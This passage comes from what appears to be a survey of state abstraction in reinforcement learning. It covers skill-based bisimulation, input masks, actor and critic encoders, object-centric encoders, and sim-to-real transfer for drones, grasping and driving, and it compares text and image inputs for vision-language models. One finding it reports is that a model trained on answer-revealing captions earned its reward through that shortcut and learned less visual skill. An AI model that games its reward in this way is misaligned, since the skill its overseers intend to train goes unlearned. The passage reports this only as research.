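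Earlier studies often played greyscale videos behind the task to show that a method could ignore distractions, but Luo and colleagues found that such videos add little difficulty. Random noise in every pixel was much harder. Good scores with a video background are therefore weak evidence that a special method is needed.

### Longer actions need less detail

An agent can also ignore more detail when each decision covers more time. A driver who decides one turn at a time needs to know which lane the car is in, but one who has a practised routine for handling the lanes can choose "go to the shop" knowing only the car's rough position in the city.

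Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, formalise this idea. They replace single actions with skills, which are short routines that each last several steps. Two situations can merge if the same skills are available in both and every skill has

- the same expected total reward, and
- the same discounted chance of ending in each group.

Details that matter only while a skill is running can therefore be left out of the planner's input, but the skill still receives the full observation. Huang and colleagues prove that joining skills end to end never requires a finer grouping and can allow a coarser one.

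They tested this with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze. The agent learned its skills and its encoder together from recorded movements. To limit what the encoder could pass on, Huang and colleagues kept each of its output numbers between −1 and 1 and added noise with standard deviation σ. Each number can then carry at most

½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits,

which is about 1.2 bits for σ = 0.5 and 10 bits for σ = 0.001. As they tightened the limit, agents with five-step skills failed first and those with 20-step skills held out longest.

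Part of this advantage may come from making fewer predictions. The agents always planned 80 steps ahead, which took 16 predictions with five-step skills but only four with 20-step skills, so errors had fewer chances to build up with the longer skills.

In a second, more direct test, Huang and colleagues trained a separate network to recover parts of the ant's state from the encoder's output. Its accuracy in recovering the ant's position (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 with 20-step skills and 56 bits, and 0.90 with five-step skills and 121 bits. For the same number of bits, the encoder preserved more about position and less about the joints' movements when skills were longer, because it had learned to drop the details that the skills could handle.

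On six navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average, while the best of six other methods reached 71%. All the agents received lists of numbers, so the results don't show that the encoder could find these details in images.

### Switching off inputs with a mask

A much simpler approach is to give each input its own volume control. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, multiply every input variable xᵢ by a learned number between 0 and 1:

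x̃ᵢ = σ(θᵢ) xᵢ.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each θᵢ starts at 0, so every input starts at half strength. Training adjusts each θᵢ along with the rest of the network, using only the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss.

The mask changes how the network learns but not what it can represent, because the next layer could cancel the mask by using larger or smaller weights.

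Senapati and Hanna tested the mask on 12 control tasks, adding 40 irrelevant variables to each. Half were random noise, and half depended on the agent's actions but had no effect on the task. Three standard algorithms all learned much more slowly with these distractors. With the mask, they performed almost as well as agents that received only the relevant variables.

With SAC, the mask also did far better on average across all 12 tasks than the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, which learns how variables affect each other before deciding which to keep. The two had similar results on the cheetah and walker tasks that Wang, Wang and colleagues had used.

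A small regression problem helps explain why irrelevant inputs slow learning even with unlimited data. A model has to learn y = mx + c but also receives a random distractor between 0 and 1. Because the distractor averages ½, the model can at first use its weight to account for part of c, and then has to correct both the weight and its estimate of c. Senapati and Hanna's equations imply that the slowest part of the error shrinks about 15 times more slowly than it would without the distractor. The mask speeds this up, but so would rescaling the distractor to mean 0 and variance 1, so the example doesn't show that a mask is necessary.

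The method's mask assigns each input one strength for the whole task, so it suits a list of variables in which the same ones are always irrelevant. It is less suited to images, where a pixel may show the background at one moment and a bullet the next. The mask also rarely switches inputs off completely. In a difficult swimming task, it gave relevant variables more weight than distractors but didn't separate them clearly.

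The mask worked when either the policy's loss or the value estimate's loss trained it alone. When both losses trained the same mask, the agents scored close to zero.

### What the policy and the value estimate need

PPO and SAC are actor-critic methods, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. The two parts often share an encoder, although they may need different information.

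*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to predict the total future reward, which depends on how many parts are left. That number has no bearing on whether the current part is faulty, so the best encoder for the critic would be useless to the actor. With separate encoders, the actor can group states by their best action without ruining the critic's estimates.

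Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen with shared and separate encoders, then measured the information in the features. The table shows how each separate encoder differed from a shared one.

| Information in the features | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
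| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The first row matters most for generalisation. An actor that can recognise a training level can memorise what to do there, which is no help on a new level. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average return on the training levels can exceed the average over all levels by at most

D √(2I / L),

where I is the information about the level in the actor's features, L is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range of possible values. With 200 levels and I = 3, the limit is 17% of that range. Reducing I by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%.

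Separate encoders improved scores on both training and new levels. The agent with separate encoders also outperformed one with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters, so extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

The rise in value information in the actor's encoder is surprising, because the actor wasn't trained to predict values. Garcin and colleagues attribute the rise to the data the agent collects. The critic's estimates influence which actions the actor learns to take, and the agent then visits situations where observations contain more information about value. The actor's encoder kept about the same share of the available information as before.

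### Different algorithms ignore different things

The learning method also affects what an encoder ignores when no special loss is added. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO on images of a branching maze. Both used the same network apart from the output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

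Some situations in the maze are mirror images of each other. Turning left in one is equivalent to turning right in the other, so they have the same value but may need different actions. DQN learned similar features for mirrored situations, while PPO learned similar features for situations that needed the same action.

To find the cause, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent that estimates values, as DQN does, but learns from fresh experience, as PPO does. Its features resembled DQN's, so the difference seems to come from what the algorithm learns to predict rather than how it collects data. However, mirrored situations always have equal values in this maze, so DQN may have grouped them by value without representing the symmetry.

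They then tested whether the features transfer between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layer and trained it on another. Over the next 20 million steps, DQN usually benefited from the earlier game, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN's advantage disappeared when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, where the symmetry runs in a different direction. The evidence that DQN's features are more reusable than PPO's is only suggestive, because each combination had just three runs.

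The result need not conflict with Garcin and colleagues' finding that the actor benefits from ignoring much of what the critic needs. Their test levels came from the same game as the training levels, so the actions kept their meaning. Features that record only the best action are less useful in a new game with different controls.

### Varying the images

Image augmentation teaches an encoder to ignore a detail by changing that detail at random during training. It might shift an image by a few pixels or alter its colours while leaving the action and reward the same, so the network has to respond correctly to many versions of the same situation. The input keeps its detail, but the designer still has to know which changes are harmless, because random recolouring would be a mistake in a game where colour matters.

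Garcin and colleagues compared augmentation with other ways of training the actor's encoder, using PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen. Only augmentation improved scores on both training and new levels for all three algorithms. Predicting the next features helped the two algorithms that trained on larger batches of data, but not PPO. Adding MICo's distance generally lowered scores. It made the actor's features carry more information about value and about which level the agent was in, when the actor needs features that carry less of both.

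Garcin and colleagues suggest that varied data matters more than exactly which quantity an extra loss trains the network to predict. The weak results for distances in Luo and colleagues' study are consistent with this.

### Encoders that learn objects in advance

Another option is to train an encoder to find objects before reinforcement learning starts. The encoder learns from unlabelled images by describing each image with several "slots" and then reconstructing the image from those slots. Ideally, each slot ends up describing one object, so the agent gets input organised by object without a hand-made detector.

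In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested several such encoders on simple two-dimensional scenes. The agent had to reach a particular object, push an object to a target area, or find the odd one out. The table below shows the success rates of their best object encoder, SLATE, with two kinds of policy network. The last column shows an ordinary image network that learned from reward alone.

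| Task | SLATE with transformer | SLATE with simple network | Ordinary image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object | 98.5% | 90% | Over 80% |
| Push an object | 79% | 3% | About 80% |
| Find the odd object | 98% | 24% | Below about 50% |
| Find the odd colour or shape | 98% | 23% | Below about 50% |

Object encoders had a large advantage when the agent had to compare objects, but little or none in the reaching and pushing tasks, and some of them failed at pushing. Encoders that compress the whole image into a single vector in advance did badly even at reaching, apparently because they lost information about individual objects.

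The transformer was essential to SLATE's success because it can compare the slots whatever their order. But it was not enough by itself. A transformer failed the comparison tasks when Yoon and colleagues gave it a fixed grid of image patches instead of objects.

SLATE also did well in a more realistic task, in which a robot finger had to touch one object before any other. It learned faster than the ordinary image network and ended with a higher success rate, even though its slots sometimes divided objects incorrectly. However, the encoder needed its own set of training images in addition to the 2 million steps of reinforcement learning.

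More recently, researchers have tried to have agents learn the relations between objects as well. In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), a language model supplies a general definition of a relation such as "left of", and the agent adjusts it through play. In Kangaroo, the agent learned that being left of a ladder matters only when both are on the same platform. In simplified versions of three Atari games, agents with learned relations matched or outperformed those with hand-written ones. In the full games, there was a trade-off between earning reward and completing the game's main goal.

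### The cost of searching for an abstraction

An agent could also choose from a list of ready-made abstractions, but this can take a great deal of data. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* that, in the worst case, the number of samples any algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

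The proof uses a branching path with two choices at each of H steps. The path has 2ᴴ possible endings (1,048,576 for 20 steps), and only one gives a reward. Each candidate abstraction puts a different ending in a group of its own and all the others in a second group. An agent that knew the right candidate would have only two groups to try. Without that knowledge, it has to visit almost every ending, because each failure rules out just one candidate.

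Choosing among candidate abstractions can take much less experience if they form a sequence in which each one subdivides the groups of the one before. The agent can then start with the coarsest and move to the next when its return is too low. But it has to know the best achievable return. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a low return is due to an abstraction that is too coarse or is the best possible in the task.

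*Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava, 2022) also works from coarse to fine, but builds the groups during learning. The agent starts by dividing each variable into one or two ranges and splits a group when the action values within it vary widely. In a taxi task, useful groups are small around the passenger before the pick-up and around the destination afterwards. The agent learned from less experience than the methods it was compared with, but it needs a list of variables as input rather than an image.

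The theorem still allows agents to learn what to ignore in some tasks. In Senapati and Hanna's tasks, SAC learned a useful mask within a million steps, even though there are more than a trillion ways to keep or drop the 40 distractors. It didn't have to test each combination separately, because the same experience helped to adjust the weight of every variable.

### Learned and hand-made abstractions compared

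A correct hand-made abstraction usually needs the least experience. In Senapati and Hanna's tests, the mask approached the performance of agents that received only the relevant variables. The same was true in the block-moving tests of Wang, Wang and colleagues. But these agents were given the relevant variables from the start, and a designer may not know which variables those are.

Learned abstractions also save less computing time than hand-made ones. A mask adds only one number per input, but DBC and similar methods must compare pairs of observations and often train a model of what happens next. An agent that learns from images must process every image in full, even after it has learned to ignore most of it. The game that Cherepanov and colleagues built can run at up to 33 million steps per second, but training PPO on its images reached only about 52,000 steps per second. Most of the time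 went on the network and the rest of the training process, so a faster game would hardly help, but a hand-made input that allows a smaller network could.

Whether hand-made or learned inputs are more robust depends on what changes. White boxes hide an object's colour even if the colour never varied in training, provided that the detector still works. A learned encoder isn't guaranteed to ignore such changes, as the failures with new backgrounds show. But hand-made inputs can fail too. In the odd-one-out tasks of Yoon and colleagues, agents that received the true list of objects succeeded almost every time with familiar colours. With new colours, their success rate fell to 30% or less, because the list identified each type of object by a number and the agents had never seen the numbers for the new types. Agents with learned object encoders also did worse with new colours, but they usually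 coped better than those with the true list.

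## Do the findings hold outside small games?

Nearly all the agents discussed so far learned in simulated games, where practice is quick and safe and software can often read every object's position from memory. A robot has to find objects with a camera, and practice on a real robot is slow and may damage it. Designers therefore often train a robot's policy in simulation and then transfer it to the robot. This gives them another reason to simplify the input, because a simplified view of a simulation can look much like a simplified view of reality.

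### From simulation to reality

Simulated images rarely match real camera images. Textures and lighting differ, and fast movement blurs real images. A policy trained on simulated images may depend on such details and fail when they change, as the grey-image agents did in recoloured Atari games.

If an abstraction removes everything that differs between a simulated image and a camera image of the same situation, the policy acts identically in both. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example by Müller and colleagues. Their policy received a mask showing only which pixels were road, and its lane-keeping on empty roads transferred from a simulator to a real toy car.

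The simulator can compute such a mask exactly, but on the real machine a detector has to produce it from the camera image. The detector therefore has to handle the visual differences between simulation and reality, and designers can train it separately on labelled images. The abstraction doesn't address differences in physics, such as a real drone being heavier than the simulated one.

The main alternative, domain randomisation, keeps the whole image and randomly varies its textures, lighting and camera angle during training. It works like the image augmentation in the last section.

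### Grasping a box

*State Representations as Incentives for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Petropoulakis, Gräf and colleagues, 2023) compares a range of inputs for a robot arm that picks up a foam box. The policy moves the gripper horizontally for 400 steps. The arm then lowers the gripper, closes it and lifts, so it picks up the box only if the policy has put the gripper in the right place.

The agents trained in simulation with PPO for 1.5 million steps, with five runs per input. They received one of the following:

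- **Exact numbers:** the gripper's horizontal distance from the box in two directions, and the angles of the arm's seven joints.
- **Predicted numbers:** the same nine numbers, estimated from an image by a separate network.
- **Plain autoencoder:** 128 numbers from a network that learned to compress an image and reconstruct it.
- **Guided autoencoder:** 128 numbers from a similar network that also had to reconstruct masks of the gripper and the box.
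- **Whole image:** an image, with an encoder that learned from the reward along with the policy.

The image-based agents were trained with domain randomisation. The table shows how often the best policy for each input picked up the box from 50 test positions. The "altered simulation" had large random changes, for example in the camera's position.

| Input | Simulation | Altered simulation | Real robot |
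|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 100% | – | 100% |
| Predicted numbers | 94% | 70% | 52% |
| Plain autoencoder | 92% | 70% | 60% |
| Guided autoencoder | 100% | 78% | 84% |
| Whole image | 78% | 44% | 24% |

The policy with exact numbers transferred perfectly, but it was given the box's position and didn't have to find the box in an image. When a network estimated the same numbers, the success rate on the real robot fell to 52%. Petropoulakis and colleagues point out that a 2° error in a joint angle can move the gripper of a 1.5-metre arm by about 5 centimetres, which is enough to miss the box. They suggest that errors in a few of an autoencoder's 128 numbers do less harm.

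The two autoencoders compress the image to the same size, so the gap between 84% and 60% comes from what they keep. The plain one weights every pixel equally, although the gripper and the box fill only a small part of the image. The guided one learns from masks which parts matter. The benefit comes from structure that the designers added through the encoder's training rather than the policy's input.

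Each result on the real robot comes from a single trained policy, so small differences mean little. The plain autoencoder's policy picked up the box 30 times out of 50 and the predicted-numbers policy 26 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The whole-image agents had not mastered the task in simulation either, where their five runs averaged 55%, so their poor result on the real robot reflects incomplete learning as well as poor transfer.

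Other grasping studies also give mixed support for discarding detail. *Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies* (2022) describes policies that learned to grasp objects in a bin even though their input left out the bin and the other objects. In *QT-Opt* (2018), which used data from 580,000 grasps by real robots, the best input discarded nothing from the camera image and added the gripper's status and its height above the bottom of the bin.

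### Racing drones

Drone racing provides the closest real-world equivalent of the Atari object masks. In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (2024), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone to fly through a series of gates using a mask that shows only the gates' inner edges. Following Atari research, they shrank the mask to 84×84 pixels.

The simulator can calculate where the edges appear in less than a tenth of a millisecond per frame, without drawing the rest of the scene. This allowed the policy to train for 400 million steps in about a day. An agent that received the drone's exact position, velocity and orientation trained in about three hours.

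A simplified input can be enough for flying a drone but not for learning to fly it. Geles and colleagues used PPO, and during training they gave the critic, which estimates values, the drone's full state. The actor, which flies the drone, received only the mask and its last three actions. When the critic also had to rely on the mask, the agents never completed a course.

For the real flights, Geles and colleagues trained a gate detector on 80,000 labelled images, a mix of real photographs, realistic simulations, and pictures of gates on random backgrounds. None of the real photographs showed the place where the drone would fly. The simulator drew 10% of the edge segments in random positions so that the policy could learn to cope with detection errors.

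The drone completed all six real flights without further training, at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour. Its laps averaged 4.68 seconds, compared with 4.70 for a policy that received the exact state. It was less precise, passing an average of 0.49 metres from the centre of each gate, compared with 0.37 for the state-based policy. When the real drone received perfect simulated edges instead of the detector's output, the distance was 0.24 metres, so detection errors and delays in the video probably caused much of the imprecision.

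The policy's main weakness comes from discarding the background. If no gate is in view for several frames, the mask is blank and the success rate drops sharply. Geles and colleagues propose fixing this with a longer memory.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025), kept the background. The researchers note that the background can help a drone navigate when it can't see a gate, and that the horizon shows which way is down. They trained their agent on colour images with DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The policy practises on these predictions.

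| | Gate edges (Geles and colleagues) | Colour images (Romero and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | 84×84 | 64×64 |
| Learning method | PPO, full state for the critic | DreamerV3 |
| Steps of practice | 400 million | About 10 million |
| Training time | About 1 day | About 10 days |
| Source of images in real flight | The drone's camera | A simulator |
| Top speed in real flight | 40 km/h | 32 km/h |

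The agent with colour images needed about a fortieth of the steps but took ten times as long to train. The learning methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input. Romero and colleagues tried PPO and SAC on the colour images too, and neither learned to fly in 20 million steps. But that is only a twentieth of the steps PPO had with gate edges, and they do not mention giving the critic the full state, so PPO's failure is weak evidence that the background made the task too hard.

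The real flights with colour images also tested less than those with gate edges. A real drone carried out the policy's commands, but the policy received images rendered by a simulator. These flights therefore show that the policy can handle real physics, but not whether it can handle real camera images. Only the policy with gate edges demonstrated visual transfer.

The colour-image agent did learn to point the camera at the next gate, a skill that Geles and colleagues had encouraged with a special reward. Romero and colleagues then added two optional gates beside the course. An agent trained with them divided its view between the required and optional gates, apparently using both as landmarks. A designer might have masked out the optional gates as irrelevant to the task.

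### Driving with fewer types of object

Behl and colleagues studied which types of object a driving policy needs to distinguish. They replaced the camera image with a semantic map, which labels each pixel with a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". Their policies learned by imitating about ten hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot, not by reinforcement learning. They tested the policies in a different simulated town and in unfamiliar weather.

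The most detailed map had 14 classes, including buildings, fences and vegetation. With perfectly accurate maps, policies that received only seven classes did slightly better than those that received all 14. Removing pavements made little further difference and left six classes: road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light.

When Behl and colleagues then relabelled lane markings as road, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%. The markings cover few pixels, but without them the images don't show where the lane ends. Discarding the previous eight classes had been harmless or helpful, so the number of classes is a poor guide to whether an abstraction is safe.

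A more realistic test used maps from trained detectors. Over five training runs, policies given a six-class map completed 58% of their drives on average, compared with 26% for policies given camera images. The results with maps also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points instead of 6.

The advantage over camera images may be smaller than these averages suggest. The image-based method's designers released their best model, which completed about 54% of drives in the same test conditions, compared with about 61% for the best policy using this type of map. They did not release the model's training data, so this comparison isn't fully controlled either.

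The results also might not carry over to reinforcement learning. An imitator has to reproduce the autopilot's actions even if they depend on information missing from its input. An agent that learns from rewards might find another way to drive, such as keeping a fixed distance from the edge of the road.

### Pretrained models that learn from rewards

Vision-language models, which can choose actions from images and text, are first trained on huge collections of both, a stage called pretraining. A small network receives the entry for "wall" in an object list as an arbitrary code and has to learn from experience that walls block movement. A vision-language model has probably learned this in pretraining, so a description in words can help it use that knowledge even if the description discards nothing relevant.

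*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on two puzzles and two games, using either images alone or images with written captions. Captions improved learning in all four tasks. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the model made little progress with images alone but soon performed almost perfectly with captions.

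The captions added structure without removing any detail, as did the object channels that Davidson and Lake added to the images in Frostbite. Meng and colleagues did not train the model on captions alone, so their experiment doesn't show whether the images still helped or whether removing them would have helped further.

Captions can also hinder a model from learning to use images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy at finding a target rose from 0.425 to 0.875 in scenes more crowded than those in training. When each training image came with a caption that answered the question, the gain was nearly two-thirds smaller.

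The caption acted as a shortcut because the model could earn the reward by reading it. The two studies are compatible because Meng and colleagues measured how well a model does a task with captions, while Ye and colleagues measured how much a model learned about finding things in images. Captions may therefore be a poor training aid for an agent that must later work from images alone.

Poor exploration, as well as poor vision, can make it hard for large models to learn from images. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares agents on image versions of two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban. Small convolutional networks scored 0.94 on FrozenLake and 0.90 on Sokoban, while an off-the-shelf vision-language model scored 0.10 and 0.14. The paper attributes the larger model's difficulty in learning directly from images to poor exploration. Using the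 small networks as "scouts" for the larger model raised its Sokoban score from 0.57 to 0.95, with images still as input.

A model can also write its own simplified description of what it sees. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents trained by reinforcement learning write these descriptions in ordinary language, as a grid of symbols or in a structured format. The agent still has the image if the description leaves something out.

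### The same games as text and as images

Other comparisons test existing models without further training. They show how well a model can use an input, but not whether the input would help it learn faster.

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It presented four puzzles either as images or as text, with the picture drawn in keyboard characters. GPT-5 did much better with text on most of the puzzles, often with three to four times the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one puzzle, worse on another and about the same on the other two.

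On a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did better with the image than with the text version. Wang and colleagues think this is because the digits made from keyboard characters were oddly shaped and hard for the models to read. A text version can preserve everything relevant and still be harder to use than an image, just as an object list can be harder to learn from.

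*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on games and gave the models a written description of the situation, either alone or with an image. The table shows the average progress of four of the models, out of a maximum of 100%.

| Model | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |

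Two of the models did worse when the image was added to the text, so extra detail can evidently distract a pretrained model even when the model could ignore it. However, the two columns don't cover the same games, because one of the six games has no image version. Gemini scored zero in that game when a safety filter blocked its requests. If the average weights each game equally, Gemini scored 25.2% on the other five with text alone, so adding the image made almost no difference to its score.

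*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a larger improvement with simplified inputs, but its experiment changes several things at once. In grid-based games, a perception module replaces the screenshot with a table of objects and coordinates taken from the game's software. Other modules record recent moves and lessons from past mistakes. With these modules, 86.7% of runs beat random play, compared with 60% without them. The overall figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the table.

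### Is vision the weak point?

Text may help these models mainly because they misread images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Two of the tested models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, each classified the errors and found nearly the same share. The figure is approximate, partly because both models judged some of their own answers. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, also found that misreading the image was the most common type of error.

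More reasoning did little to correct these mistakes. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on four tries each. When they lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on visual ones. A text description could therefore help by supplying facts that the model cannot get by thinking longer about the image.

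The 73% figure comes from single questions, 58% of which included an image and all of which came from a set that earlier models had sometimes answered wrongly. It therefore doesn't measure how often vision fails in games. The gap between text and images is also much smaller in the best recent models. By the same strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 90% on visual ones. The advantage of text that Wang and colleagues found with GPT-5 may therefore be smaller with current models.

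### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies of pretrained models uses reinforcement learning to train the same model on text alone, images alone and both together, then tests all three versions on altered forms of the task. In such an experiment, the text would need to contain everything relevant in the image, because otherwise a difference in results could come from missing information rather than from the format. The experiment would also need a version in which a detector produces the text from the image, since text taken directly from a game's software contains no detection errors.

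For robots, the most useful missing experiment would compare policies given a mask, a full image or both, with the same learning method and a real camera. The drone studies come close to this, but they use different learning methods, and only one used the drone's own camera. Giving the policy both the gate edges and the colour image would show whether it can transfer as reliably as it does with edges alone and still use the background when no gate is in view.
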